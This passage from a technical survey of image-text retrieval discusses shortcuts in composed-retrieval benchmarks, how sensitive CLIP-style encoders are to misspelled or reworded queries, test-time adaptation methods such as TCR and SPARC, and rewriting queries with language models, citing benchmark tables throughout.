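| Either is enough | 20.9% | 1.5% | 6.9% | 21.4% |
| Requires composition | 6.5% | 24.4% | 6.9% | 24.1% |
| Unresolved | 9.9% | 43.4% | 54.5% | 1.4% |

One CIRR text asks for a barber shop with only men posing for a photograph. The model GME-Qwen2VL ranks the target first from the text alone and 21,172nd from the image alone. Given both, it ranks the target fourth, so adding the image slightly worsens the ranking. By contrast, one LaSCo text reads "Ew, no one would do that", and the same model ranks the target second from the image alone. The CIRR text "Add three more dogs" needs both the text and the image. GME-Qwen2VL ranks that target first with both, 222nd with the text alone and 610th with the image alone.

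Whether a shortcut works depends on the gallery as well as the query. "Three bottles of soft drink" is enough to find the target if few other images show three bottles, but not in a supermarket's catalogue. An operator can test for shortcuts by running the three conditions on a sample of real composed queries, with one model and the system's own gallery. If text alone finds nearly as many targets as both inputs do, a better way of combining the inputs would improve retrieval little.

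### The effect of taking the best of eleven models

The best-rank rule may overstate the problem because it gives each query 22 chances to count as a shortcut, two for each of eleven models, while a real system uses one model.

On CIRR, eleven models together solve 83.6% of queries from one input alone, compared with 64.4% for the model that solves the most this way. The combined rate is higher because different models find different targets. Chance does not explain these rates, since 22 random orderings of a gallery the size of CIRR's would put the target in the top ten for at most about 1% of queries.

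The difference is larger on the other benchmarks. A model's shortcut rate cannot exceed the sum of its text-only and image-only recall, which Attimonelli and colleagues report for each model. The highest sum for any model is 17.8% on FashionIQ, 20.8% on LaSCo and 52.7% on CIRCO. On FashionIQ and LaSCo, any one model's shortcut rate is therefore at most slightly more than half the headline rate.

Attimonelli and colleagues defend the rule by leaving out each model in turn, and the CIRR rate stays between 82.7% and 83.2%. No single model drives the result, but every run still includes ten models, so this test does not answer the objection. A stricter cutoff, which requires the target to be in the first five results, is more informative and still gives a CIRR rate of 75.4%.

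The pooled rate is suitable for deciding which queries to remove from a benchmark, because a future model might exploit any of the shortcuts. The single-model rate better indicates how much of one system's score shortcuts could explain. Even if the rate is 64.4%, most CIRR queries do not test composition, so a gain on CIRR, including GRAPE's, could come from clearer text without better use of the image.

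### The cleaned set

Many queries are still flawed after the shortcuts are removed. Nine researchers checked 4,741 of the remaining queries, covering all those from CIRR and CIRCO and samples of 2,000 each from FashionIQ and LaSCo, and found only 1,689 (35.6%) well formed. Most of the rejected queries were too broad, meaning that at least ten gallery images fitted them. Wrong targets were also common among unresolved queries, accounting for up to 32% of rejections, so some of the hardest queries were impossible to answer correctly.

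The judgements are only moderately reliable. When all nine people rated the same 50 queries, they were unanimous on 44% of them. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46.

The 1,689 well-formed queries make up the validated part of CIRCUS (Composed Image Retrieval Cleaned of Unimodal Shortcuts). The table gives R@10 for Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the strongest models in the audit.

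| Benchmark | Both inputs | Text only | Image only | Both inputs, validated CIRCUS queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRR | 70.1% | 46.6% | 18.2% | 24.1% |
| FashionIQ | 32.6% | 15.3% | 2.5% | 28.5% |
| LaSCo | 13.3% | 12.1% | 7.7% | 13.5% |
| CIRCO | 86.4% | 20.9% | 25.9% | 71.4% |

The CIRR score falls from 70.1% to 24.1% after filtering, but shortcuts may not account for the whole drop. The filter removes every query whose target is easy to find from the image or the text alone, so the remaining queries are harder in general. On FashionIQ, the average score of the eleven models changes only from 25.4% to 23.6%, which is within sampling error.

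Attimonelli and colleagues also report that combining image and text matters more on the cleaned set. On CIRR, the relative advantage in nDCG of using both inputs over the better single one rises from 0.14 to 0.36. Some of this increase comes from the selection itself, because they chose queries on which single inputs performed poorly.

CIRCUS is most useful for checking models that already do well on the full benchmarks. Its CIRCO part has only 42 queries. Its CIRR part has 303, so the standard error of the 24.1% score there is about 2.5 points, and the next model's 22.6% is not reliably lower.

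### Searching for one particular object

Psomas and colleagues built i-CIR in the opposite order from older benchmarks. They first chose an object, such as the Temple of Poseidon, and a sensible change, such as "at sunset", then collected matching images. They also added images that match only one part of the query, such as the temple in daylight or a different temple at sunset. The benchmark has 202 objects and 1,883 composed queries. Each object has its own gallery, averaging about 3,700 images, so that people could check the labels.

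These near misses make a small gallery difficult. Psomas and colleagues needed more than 40 million random web images to lower the simple product method's score as much as the small gallery did.

They also tested three simple CLIP-based methods, varying the weighting from text only to image only. On i-CIR, the best mixture beat the better single input by an average of 14.9 points of mean average precision. The gain was 6.8 points on CIRCO, 5.0 on FashionIQ and 3.0 on CIRR. Text alone always beat image alone on FashionIQ and CIRR. This result, from a different kind of model and without pooling, supports the audit's finding about CIRR.

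Composed queries are also sensitive to wording. Psomas and colleagues used ChatGPT to rewrite the short texts in a subset of i-CIR in three ways. The relational version, for example, changed "with fog" to "the same object instance depicted in the image but with fog".

| Wording | BASIC | FreeDom | MagicLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, such as "crowded" | 47.4% | 25.1% | 32.0% |
| Longer, such as "in a dense and crowded scene" | 45.0% | 23.9% | 26.9% |
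| Relational, referring to the object in the image | 39.0% | 19.0% | 29.3% |
| Instructional, beginning with a command | 37.5% | 18.3% | 28.9% |

BASIC and FreeDom use CLIP's encoders without further training. Their scores drop by about a fifth to a quarter when the text refers to the image or gives a command, because captions rarely contain such phrases and CLIP cannot interpret them properly. MagicLens, which was trained on queries that combine an image with text, loses only 8–10% with these wordings but 16% when the text is merely longer.

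Rewriting instructions as short descriptions can help. When Psomas and colleagues did this for ten CIRR instructions, BASIC's score rose from 18.0% to 44.4%. They chose the ten by hand, so the size of the gain is unreliable. Still, operators who combine CLIP vectors can easily try removing phrases such as "the object in the image" before encoding the text. The experiment did not include generalist models, which may handle instructions better.

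### Several correct answers and known wrong ones

A system that returns one correct image and nine wrong ones can get full credit under recall. *PinPoint* (Mahadev, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Pinterest, also evaluates the other nine results. It has 7,635 queries on subjects such as fashion and home decoration, and a gallery of 109,601 images. Each query has an average of 9.1 images labelled correct and 32.8 labelled wrong, such as a red shirt when the user asked for a blue one. Three language models proposed and screened the labels, and people checked those the models agreed on.

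The table gives mean average precision over the first ten results and the rate of explicit wrong answers among them.

| Method | Precision score | Explicit wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP 2, image only | 1.7% | 16.4% |
| MetaCLIP 2, text only | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| MetaCLIP 2, sum of the vectors | 4.4% | 7.2% |
| MagicLens (large CLIP) | 15.5% | 15.1% |
| MMRet-MLLM-S1 | 22.4% | 9.1% |
| MMRet-MLLM-S1 with reranking | 29.0% | 5.6% |

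Adding the image and text vectors does little better than using the text alone, even with a recent CLIP-style model. MMRet-MLLM-S1, an embedding model based on a large vision-language model, scores five times as high as this sum. However, it also returns more of the images designated as wrong answers, which resemble the reference image but do not show the requested change. Using GPT-5 to turn the combined query into a text description and then searching with MetaCLIP 2 scored 26.6%, slightly better than MMRet-MLLM-S1 alone.

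Mahadev and colleagues reranked the retrieved images by showing a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the query with one image at a time and asking whether the image was relevant. They then sorted the images by the probability of "yes". This requires no training and no new index, but takes about 120 milliseconds per image on one graphics processor, so checking 50 images one after another would take six seconds.

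Each PinPoint query also comes in six wordings. The average difference between the best and worst wording was 16.2 points for MMRet-MLLM-S1 and 11.4 for the MetaCLIP 2 sum. Mahadev and colleagues suggest that stronger models have overfitted to particular phrasings. The numbers do not establish this, because a method that fails on nearly every wording can only show a small difference. The difference is 0.7 times the average score for MMRet-MLLM-S1 and 2.6 times the average score for the MetaCLIP 2 sum.

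About 13% of the queries contain two reference images, such as a dress and a pair of shoes to combine in one outfit. With reranking, MMRet-MLLM-S1 scored 32.4% on queries with one image and 6.7% on those with two. LinCIR, a method that turns the image into a word-like token for CLIP's text encoder, scored 12.1% and 4.2%. Mahadev and colleagues conclude that reranking does not help with two images, but they list identical scores with and without it for three models. Averaged over all queries, those scores match the reranked results, so the effect of reranking on two-image queries remains unknown.

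### Products with several conditions

*Beyond Global Similarity* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces MCMR, a product-search benchmark built from Amazon listings, with 3,997 queries and 104,981 products. The queries are text, and each product combines a photograph with a written description. Each query sets several conditions, some visible only in the photograph, such as texture, and others found only in the description, such as material. MCMR therefore tests whether a model uses both parts of a mixed input, though it does not test queries that combine an image with text.

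The table shows R@1 when the stored vector covers both parts of the listing or only one.

| Model | Photograph and description | Photograph only | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 26.6% | 11.5% | 8.6% |
| LLaVE-7B | 25.0% | 0.9% | 12.0% |
| MM-Embed | 21.7% | 13.2% | 13.0% |
| GME-Qwen2VL | 21.2% | 21.8% | 10.6% |
| LamRA-Qwen2.5VL | 18.0% | 18.1% | 7.3% |

CORAL does better when the query includes both the photograph and the description. GME-Qwen2VL does slightly better without the description, with R@10 rising from 45.7% to 51.1%. It can use descriptions, since it reaches 10.6% with the description alone, but it uses them poorly when a photograph is present. LLaVE, by contrast, barely works without text.

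Reranking again helps considerably. Lu and colleagues had several vision-language models rerank LLaVE's first 50 results, and the best model put the right product first in 92.4% of cases. That figure must exclude queries whose product was not among the 50, because LLaVE's R@50 is only 72.0%. Over all queries, the best model's success rate is about 66%, compared with 25.0% for LLaVE alone.

### How well generalist models use both inputs

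The best generalist models can combine an image with text, and they do so much better than a sum of CLIP vectors. The clearest evidence is from CIRCO, where Qwen3-VL-8B finds 86.4% of targets with both inputs, while its text-only and image-only recall add up to 46.8%. The model therefore solves at least 39.6% of the queries only when it has both inputs. The same calculation gives a minimum of 14.8% on FashionIQ and 5.3% on CIRR. It gives no useful minimum on LaSCo, where the two single-input scores add up to more than the combined one.

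Some models gain little or nothing from the reference image. On LaSCo, Rzen-Embed's R@10 is 12.8% with both inputs and 13.6% with the text alone. On CIRR, adding the image raises E5-Omni's R@10 by 7.7 points, but raises its nDCG over the whole ranking only from 32.0% to 32.4%. Which input a model neglects also depends on the task. GME-Qwen2VL finds 51.9% of CIRR targets from the text and 16.2% from the image, yet on MCMR it relies on photographs and gets no benefit from descriptions. A model's average score on a broad benchmark therefore does not reliably predict which input it will neglect in a particular system.

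Harder questions about the image lower recall further. In *RMIR*, Li, Kotian and colleagues wrote queries that require an inference, such as a photograph of a lighthouse with a question about what must operate inside the glass at the top. The best model, UME-R1-7B, generates reasoning text before it produces the query vector. It retrieved 46.5% of the correct images in its first 20 results, compared with 38.7% for VLM2Vec, which has the same underlying vision-language model but produces its vector directly. Li, Kotian and colleagues have not measured how many of these queries can be solved from the text or the image alone, so such queries may account for part of both scores.

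## Misspelled and reworded queries, and adapting the encoder as they arrive

Small changes in wording can alter the results even when a query is short and in English. A user may type "a dog on teh beach", enter two keywords instead of a sentence, or write "bike" instead of "bicycle". The ranking can change without becoming less accurate.

### Changes in the ranking

In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) tested seven CLIP-style models. They searched about a million video frames with 190 English queries, then reworded each query and searched again.

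| Class of change | Examples | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Typing errors, capital letters, punctuation | Smallest, but even an added full stop changes the results |
| Syntactic | Keeping only the keywords or nouns, shuffling them | Large when words are missing, smaller when only their order changes |
| Semantic | Synonyms, paraphrases | Large, although the meaning stays the same |

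Their main measure, instability, is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for rankings with nothing in common. If $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the first $k$ results for the two wordings, it equals

$$1-(1-p)\sum_{k\ge 1}p^{k-1}\,\frac{|A_k\cap B_k|}{k},\qquad p=0.99$$

(This is the standard formula. The version printed in the paper is probably a misprint, because it would give two identical rankings an instability of 0.95.) Tran and Rossetto report a baseline instability of 0.57. With $p = 0.99$, however, the first ten results account for only 27% of the weight, so the figure mostly reflects changes further down the ranking than many users look.

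Tran and Rossetto also divide instability by the distance that the query vector moved. Trivial edits, such as changes to punctuation, score highest on this brittleness index, partly because dividing by a small distance inflates the ratio. If a full stop moves the vector by 0.01 and causes an instability of 0.1, the ratio is 10. A paraphrase that moves the vector by 0.2 can reach at most 5, because instability cannot exceed 1. Still, an operator can easily avoid the instability caused by final punctuation by removing it before encoding a query.

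Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues (2025), in *PRSM*, propose a simpler measure, the Paraphrase Ranking Stability Metric. Let $T_a$ be the set of the first $k$ results for version $a$ of a query. With $m$ versions there are $\binom{m}{2}$ pairs, and the local form of the measure is the average share of results that a pair has in common:

$$\binom{m}{2}^{-1}\sum_{a<b}\frac{\lvert T_a\cap T_b\rvert}{k}$$

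They applied it to CLIP with captions such as "A photo of a young female academic".

| Change to the caption | Share of the first 100 results in common |
|---|---|
| "An image of" becomes "a picture of" | 89% |
| "An image of" disappears | 79% |
| A synonym replaces one attribute, such as "young" | 70–74% |
| Synonyms replace both attributes | 63% |
| A language model paraphrases the whole caption | 64% |

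The global form of PRSM correlates the two complete rankings. It stays below 0.04 in every test, which Schlegel and colleagues interpret as severe instability. That is hard to reconcile with the overlaps, because two queries that share 89% of their first 100 results and 93% of their first 1,000 should also rank most other images similarly. The correlation is also slightly higher for full paraphrases (0.030) than for a changed opening (0.024), the reverse of the pattern in the table. The calculation may contain an error, so the overlaps are safer to rely on.

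Neither study measured recall, which barely changed when the attribute searches described earlier began with a different phrase.

### Accuracy on COCO-C and Flickr-C

COCO-C and Flickr-C measure retrieval accuracy on corrupted queries. In their 2024 paper on test-time adaptation, Li and colleagues built them by corrupting the queries of COCO (5,000 images) and Flickr30k (1,000 images) while leaving the gallery unchanged. They used 15 kinds of corruption for text queries and 16 for image queries, such as blur and snow. The team first fine-tuned BLIP, a 2022 vision-language model, on the clean version of each dataset so that the corruption would be the main difference between training and test.

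The table gives R@1 for image retrieval at maximum severity. The examples are all versions of "A train traveling down tracks next to a brick building", and the test captions may contain more errors than these.

| Corruption | Example | COCO-C | Flickr-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters replaced | "doPn tracks" | 9.4% | 18.0% |
| Characters inserted | "traGcks" | 11.3% | 18.4% |
| Characters deleted | "trveling" | 11.4% | 22.5% |
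| Characters swapped | "rtaveilng" | 18.9% | 30.4% |
| Scanning errors | "travelin9 down track8" | 31.4% | 53.5% |
| Synonyms | "jaunt down running adjacent to" | 43.6% | 68.3% |
| Words swapped | "A building traveling down tracks next to a brick train" | 50.3% | 76.9% |
| Translated and translated back | "A train runs down the tracks" | 54.2% | 79.8% |
| Passive voice | "Tracks … are being traveled down by a train" | 54.9% | 79.9% |
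| Formal style | "A train moving down tracks" | 56.6% | 82.1% |

Typing errors do far more damage than changes of style, probably because the tokenizer splits a misspelled word into pieces that rarely appeared together in training. The score for swapped words is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because swapping words can change what the query describes. BLIP still ranks the original photograph first about half the time, even when the new query describes something the photograph doesn't show, such as a brick train, so it largely ignores which word describes which object.

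The lowest scores overstate the effect of an ordinary typing error because they come from the highest of seven severity levels. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) changed only one or two characters in each of 1,000 COCO queries, choosing edits that moved the query towards an unrelated text. R@1 for a large CLIP model fell from 49.1% to 37.3% with one edit and to 30.7% with two. An accidental error would usually do less harm than these deliberately chosen edits.

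### How TCR updates the query encoder

Test-time adaptation updates part of a model on unlabelled queries as they arrive. Li and colleagues' method is called TCR (Test-time adaptation for Cross-modal Retrieval). It tries to reverse two effects of query shift, the bunching of queries and the wider modality gap. For text queries, it processes 64 at a time as follows:

1. Encode the queries and take the nearest image in the gallery as each query's provisional match.
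2. Use the similarities to compute how probable each of these 64 matches is for each query. Leaving out the rest of the gallery makes the probabilities less dependent on its size.
3. Select the 30% of query-image pairs that look most like the model's original training data. These are pairs whose two vectors lie close together while each lies far from the average of its own kind.
4. Take two targets from the selected pairs: their modality gap, $\Delta_S$, and their highest entropy, $E_m$. (Entropy is high when a query's probability is spread over many matches.)
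5. Adjust the query encoder to reduce the sum of three losses, then move on to the next batch.

The three losses are

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}e^{-\lVert q_i-\bar q\rVert/10}+(\Delta_T-\Delta_S)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\max\left(1-\frac{E_i}{E_m},0\right)E_i$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $\bar q$ the average query, $\Delta_T$ the current gap, $E_i$ the entropy of query $i$, and $n$ the number of queries with a weight above zero. The first term spreads the queries out. The second moves the gap towards its target, and the third makes the model more confident about queries on which it is already fairly confident. If $E_m$ is 1, a query with an entropy of 0.5 gets half weight and a query with an entropy of 1.2 gets none.

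TCR changes only the query encoder's normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network. The gallery encoder stays fixed, so the operator can keep the existing index.

### Why closing the gap completely does not help

Li and colleagues also moved the query vectors directly, without any training. R@1 rose when they spread the queries out, but it did not keep rising as they closed the modality gap. The toy search from the start of the report shows why. Closing a share $\lambda$ of the gap changes the score of image $x$ to

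$$q\cdot x-\lambda(\bar q-\bar x)\cdot x$$

where $\bar x$ is the average image vector. The second term does not depend on the individual query, so it favours the same images in every search. The table applies the formula to the English query for a dog and the Swahili query for a red bicycle. (It omits the final normalisation, which does not affect the order.)

| Share of the gap closed | Dog query: dog image | Dog query: bicycle image | Bicycle query: dog image | Bicycle query: bicycle image |
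|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Half | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| All | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 1.02 |

With half the gap closed, both searches succeed. With all of it closed, the bicycle comes first even for the dog query.

Spreading the queries out works differently. Doubling each query's distance from the average replaces $q$ with $2q-\bar q$, which ranks images by

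$$q\cdot x-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar q\cdot x$$

An image therefore loses points for resembling the average query. In the toy search, this step alone puts the bicycle ahead of the dog for the Swahili query, by 1.02 to 0.96, and leaves the dog first for the English one. But the average has to come from varied queries, because if everyone in a batch is looking for bicycles, this method penalises bicycles.

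Li and colleagues' other results also suggest that spread matters more than the exact gap. They estimate the gap on data like BLIP's training data at 0.67. When they adapted BLIP to ordinary COCO captions with an earlier method, EATA, the final gap was also 0.67 and R@1 was 47.9%. With TCR, the final gap was 0.64, but the spread was wider and R@1 was 48.9%.

### Large gains for images, small gains for text

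The table compares BLIP's average R@1 on COCO-C before and after adaptation. The middle column gives results for a version that only moves the query vectors, doubling their spread and adjusting the gap to its target.

| Corrupted queries | BLIP | Vectors moved, no training | TCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, all 16 kinds | 45.0% | 52.7% | 59.1% |
| Text, all 15 kinds | 40.9% | 41.8% | 42.3% |
| Text, character changes | 16.5% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
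| Text, word changes | 50.6% | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| Text, sentence changes | 55.7% | 56.5% | 56.4% |

TCR adds 14.1 points for images but only 1.4 for text. Just moving the vectors gives more than half of the text gain with almost no computation.

One limit on TCR is that it learns from its own guesses. Suppose that a query has two candidates, and let $s$ be the right image's similarity minus the wrong one's. If $p$ is the probability of the right image and $\tau$ the temperature, the derivative of the entropy $E$ is

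$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial s}=-\frac{s}{\tau^2}\,p(1-p)$$

Reducing entropy therefore puts the leading image further ahead, which increases $s$ if that image is the right one and decreases it if it is the wrong one. The right image may not be among the candidates, because step 2 considers only images that ranked first for some query in the batch.

With replaced characters, R@1 is 9.4%, so only about six of the 64 provisional matches in a batch are right. TCR selects 19 of these pairs to set its targets, so at least two-thirds of them would be wrong even with the best possible selection. It also keeps the best pairs from up to ten batches, which may increase the share that are right. The entropy threshold filters out uncertain matches, but wrong matches made with high confidence still pass.

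Bad guesses do not fully explain the difference between images and text, because images with zoom blur start even lower, at 8.4%, and TCR raises them to 32.2%. The kind of damage probably matters too, since zoom blur distorts every photograph in a similar way and one adjustment to the normalisation layers can help them all. Typing errors damage different words in different queries, and rescaling cannot easily recover a word that the tokenizer has broken up. Li and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times lower for text queries with BLIP, which may have contributed to the smaller gain.

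Adaptation can also reduce accuracy. Tent, an early method that only minimises entropy, lowered CLIP's R@1 for finding COCO images from 33.0% to 27.6%, while TCR raised it to 36.5%. In a test on fashion photographs, TCR raised the average R@1 for finding descriptions from 21.6% to 24.5% but lowered R@1 for shorts from 17.9% to 8.5%.

When a stream mixes different kinds of queries, updates that suit one group can also erase knowledge that others need. In a 2025 extension called REST, Li and colleagues found that Tent's updates on varied queries partly opposed the updates that the original training data would produce. REST removes the conflicting part of each update. It also covers composed queries in which both the reference image and the text are corrupted.

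### Training on damaged queries in advance

An operator can avoid learning from guesses by damaging clean queries on purpose, since the correct result is then known. Abad Rocamora and colleagues do this for typing errors. For each of 80,000 captions $S$, they try random character edits and keep the edited version $S'$ that moves the embedding furthest. They then train a new text encoder $f$ to reduce

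$$\lVert f_{\text{CLIP}}(S)-f(S')\rVert^2$$

so that the misspelled caption gets the vector that the original CLIP gave the clean one.

| R@1 on COCO, large CLIP model | No edits | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoders | 49.1% | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| Retrained encoders | 48.7% | 45.1% | 40.2% |

The bottom row also uses a retrained image encoder, so it does not show the exact gain with an existing index. The new text encoder still works with the original image encoder. On ImageNet classification, this combination scores 73.4%, compared with 76.4% for the original pair. For a larger model, the loss is 0.2 points.

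Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, leave both encoders unchanged and train a small network to correct the query vector. Their November 2026 method is designed for incomplete queries. In training, they delete 25%, 50% or 75% of a caption's words, and the network learns to move the resulting vector towards that of the full caption and its image. If $h(q)$ is the network's output, the corrected vector is

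$$g(q)=\frac{q+r}{\lVert q+r\rVert},\qquad r=h(q)-(h(q)\cdot q)\,q$$

The correction $r$ is perpendicular to $q$, so its length determines how far the query turns. The search uses a renormalised mixture of 60% corrected and 40% original vector. A separate loss penalises corrections that reduce the lead of a correct image that already ranked first. The text network has only about half a million parameters for the smaller CLIP models, and the index stays the same.

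The table gives R@1 for finding COCO images with a small CLIP model.

| Query | Original CLIP | TCR | SPARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete caption | 30.5% | 34.3% | 38.8% |
| 25% of words deleted | 19.6% | 22.7% | 27.6% |
| 50% of words deleted | 9.6% | 10.8% | 14.1% |
| 75% of words deleted | 2.4% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| COCO-C, all severities | 20.2% | 23.2% | 28.4% |

SPARC scores highest throughout, but it improves results on complete captions as much as on corrupted ones, and corruption lowers scores by about 10 points with or without it. Much of the gain must therefore come from learning COCO's images and captions rather than from handling corruption, since Mao and colleagues trained the network on COCO's training set. SPARC looks more robust in relative terms, keeping 73% of its clean score on COCO-C compared with 66% for the original CLIP.

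The same effect may explain why TCR gains 3 points on COCO-C here but only 1.4 with BLIP. Li and colleagues had already fine-tuned BLIP on COCO, so there was less left to learn about the dataset. The two sets of COCO-C scores are not directly comparable, because Mao and colleagues average over 60 text conditions of varying severity, half of them character errors.

SPARC also helps a newer model, SigLIP 2. With a quarter of the words deleted, it raises R@1 on COCO from 33.1% to 36.8%, while fine-tuning the whole model gives 32.9%. Mao and colleagues trained a new network for each dataset and model, so an operator would need captioned images from the system's own domain to use SPARC.

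Neither Li and colleagues nor Mao and colleagues use a spelling corrector as a baseline. Operators should first try correcting the query with a spelling corrector or a language model, because removing a typing error before encoding is simpler than repairing its effect on the vector.

### Other languages and longer queries

These text tests use short English queries. Even the captions translated into another language are translated back into English before they reach the encoder. *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* (2026) extends the tests to video search, but its simulated query shifts use the same 15 kinds of text corruption. The results therefore do not show whether TCR or SPARC would help with queries in Swahili or with a pasted paragraph.

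Both will probably run into difficulties. SigLIP 2 finds the right image for only 2.2% of Telugu captions, so only one or two provisional matches in a batch of 64 would be right. But Swahili captions lie unusually close together in MetaCLIP 2's embedding space, and spreading them out might help. An operator could test this without changing the model or the index by subtracting half the average Swahili query embedding from each Swahili query embedding before searching.

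SPARC learns from captions with missing words, but a long query, such as a pasted paragraph, has too many. Updating the normalisation layers might make the encoder use later words more, but neither this nor correcting the query vector can restore words past the token limit, such as "cat" in the kitchen example.

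## Turning a query into a short English description with a language model

A language model can rewrite a query before any encoder receives it. It can correct a typing error, translate from Swahili, or move the mention of the cat in the kitchen example to the front of the text, all without changing the encoders or the index. However, each search then needs an extra model call, and the language model can introduce mistakes. The retriever ranks images by the rewritten text alone, so a wrong word in it does as much harm as if the user had typed it.

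### Three worked queries

In each case, the language model should write one short English sentence, worded like a caption, with the main object first. About 20 tokens is a sensible length for the original CLIP.

A good translation of the Swahili query "mwanamke aliyevaa gauni la rangi ya majani" is "a woman in a green dress". "Rangi ya majani" is an ordinary Swahili term for green, but it literally means "colour of leaves", so a literal translation is "a woman in a dress the colour of leaves". An English speaker would understand this version, but the word "leaves" may raise the ranking of garden photographs.

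Some queries have more than one correct translation. The Swahili query "Ndege juu ya bahari" can mean a bird or an aeroplane above the sea, and the language model can't see the image the user wants, which would show which is meant. Human translators face the same problem when they work from text alone, as they did for the translated German captions in *Quantifying the Gaps Between Translation and Native Perception in Training* (2024). An operator can search with both translations and merge the results.

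A passage from a document needs cutting as well as rewording:

By then the council had refused the plan twice. Engineers blamed the spring floods. The old stone bridge had lost one of its three arches, and repairs would cost more than the town collected in a year.

1. Delete everything that a photograph cannot show, which here means the council, the engineers' opinion and the cost.
2. Keep the objects that remain, with their visible properties.
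3. Join them into a caption: "an old stone bridge with one of its three arches missing".

A typical error is the description "an old stone bridge collapsing in a flood". The passage gives the flood as a cause but does not say that the picture shows it, so this invented detail would raise the ranking of the wrong photographs.

A composed query combines an image with text, such as a photograph of a blue car with the words "but red". The language model describes the photograph ("a blue hatchback beside a stone wall"), applies the change ("a red hatchback beside a stone wall") and drops the wall, which the user probably doesn't care about, leaving "a red hatchback". If it instead writes "the same car but in red", the description doesn't identify which car is meant.

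### Translated queries compared with a multilingual encoder

*Parameter-Efficient Cross-lingual Transfer of Vision and Language Models via Translation-based Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2023) compares translating captions into English for the original CLIP with using Multilingual-CLIP, which keeps CLIP's image encoder but replaces its text encoder with a multilingual one. The comparison used Google Translate and XTD, a benchmark with captions in 11 languages for the same 1,000 images. CLIP with translated captions could beat Multilingual-CLIP with untranslated ones, but Multilingual-CLIP with translated captions performed best of the three.

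Without translation, Multilingual-CLIP's R@1 was 63.4% in English and averaged 57.4% in the other ten languages, with a 16-point gap between the best and worst languages. The full training-free method, which combines translation with an English opening such as "a photo of", raised the average to 59.9% and narrowed the gap to 10.8 points. If English was the best language in both cases, the lowest score rose from 47.4% to 53.2%.

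This comparison is older than MetaCLIP 2 and SigLIP 2, and XTD has no language as rare on the web as Swahili or Telugu. For MetaCLIP 2, the Flickr30k-200 results from Han and colleagues give a rough upper limit of 86.3%, the English score, which a translator would reach if it recovered the benchmark's original English sentences exactly.

| Language | R@1 for finding captions, MetaCLIP 2 | Most that translation could add |
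|---|---|---|
| French | 82.2% | 4.1 points |
| German | 80.9% | 5.4 points |
| Hindi | 75.7% | 10.6 points |
| Chinese | 70.7% | 15.6 points |
| Korean | 67.5% | 18.8 points |
| Average of five low-resource languages | 60.4% | 25.9 points |

A real translator would recover less than this, especially where the benchmark's translation had lost a detail. For French and German, a few translation errors could cancel the gain. Low-resource languages have much more room for improvement, but machine translation also tends to be worse for them.

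### ReCQR and the share of the gain that rewriting captures

In conversations, as in long passages, the useful words are scattered among others that describe nothing in the picture. A user who has been discussing football may finally ask for "that scene on a cloudy day", which means little on its own. *ReCQR* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models turn such requests into complete ones. Its benchmark is useful because it includes an ideal rewrite to compare against, which many rewriting studies lack.

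The conversations were built backwards from COCO photographs. One model captioned a photograph, and a second turned the caption into a complete request, which serves as the ideal rewrite. The second model then wrote a conversation around the request and cut from the request anything the conversation already contained. GPT-4 scored the results, and two people checked each one that passed. The final set has 4,000 text-only conversations and 3,000 that also contain an image, with 500 of each kind for testing.

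The retriever was always CLIP ViT-B/32, so only the query text changed. The table gives R@1 and the share of the possible gain, which is 0% for the original request and 100% for the ideal rewrite.

| Query given to CLIP | Text conversations: R@1 | Share of gain | Conversations with an image: R@1 | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 3.6% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, untuned | 13.6% | 53% | 0.2% | −17% |
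| LLaVA-1.6, untuned | 11.4% | 41% | 2.8% | −2% |
| GLM-4.1V, untuned | 15.4% | 63% | 6.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, tuned on text | 19.2% | 83% | 6.2% | 17% |
| LLaVA-1.6, tuned on text | 18.8% | 81% | 7.6% | 26% |
| GLM-4.1V, tuned on text | 19.6% | 85% | 2.6% | −3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, tuned on text, then images | 18.0% | 77% | 11.6% | 49% |
| LLaVA-1.6, tuned on text, then images | 17.6% | 74% | 13.2% | 58% |
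| GLM-4.1V, tuned on text, then images | 17.6% | 74% | 12.2% | 52% |
| Ideal rewrite | 22.4% | 100% | 20.4% | 100% |
| Caption | 27.8% | 129% | 24.2% | 122% |

In text conversations, untuned models capture 41% to 63% of the possible gain. Models tuned on text alone capture more than 80%, and further tuning on images lowers this to 74% to 77%. Better rewriting could therefore add only about three points of R@1. The best rewriter captures almost the same share of the possible gain at R@10, raising the score from 13.6% for the original request to 45.4%, compared with 51.2% for the ideal rewrite and 56.4% for the caption. With 500 queries, the standard error of each tuned score is about 1.8 points, so the table does not show which tuned model is best.

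Conversations that include an image are harder to rewrite. The best model achieves 58% of the gain, and several models produce rewrites that do worse than the original request. Untuned Qwen scores only 0.2%, probably because its output was not a usable query, though Hu and colleagues do not explain the score.

The caption beats the ideal rewrite by four to five points. One reason may be that the caption comes directly from the photograph, while the ideal rewrite rewords the caption and can lose details. The best text rewriter captures 66% of the gain when measured against the caption, compared with 85% when measured against the ideal rewrite.

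These shares are probably higher than an operator would see with real users. A language model deliberately removed words from the original requests, which lowers the starting score, and the missing words are usually in the conversation. Real users may never mention the detail that would identify the picture. Hu and colleagues also do not report the gallery size, so their recall figures are not comparable with those from other benchmarks.

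### PlugIR and questions to the user

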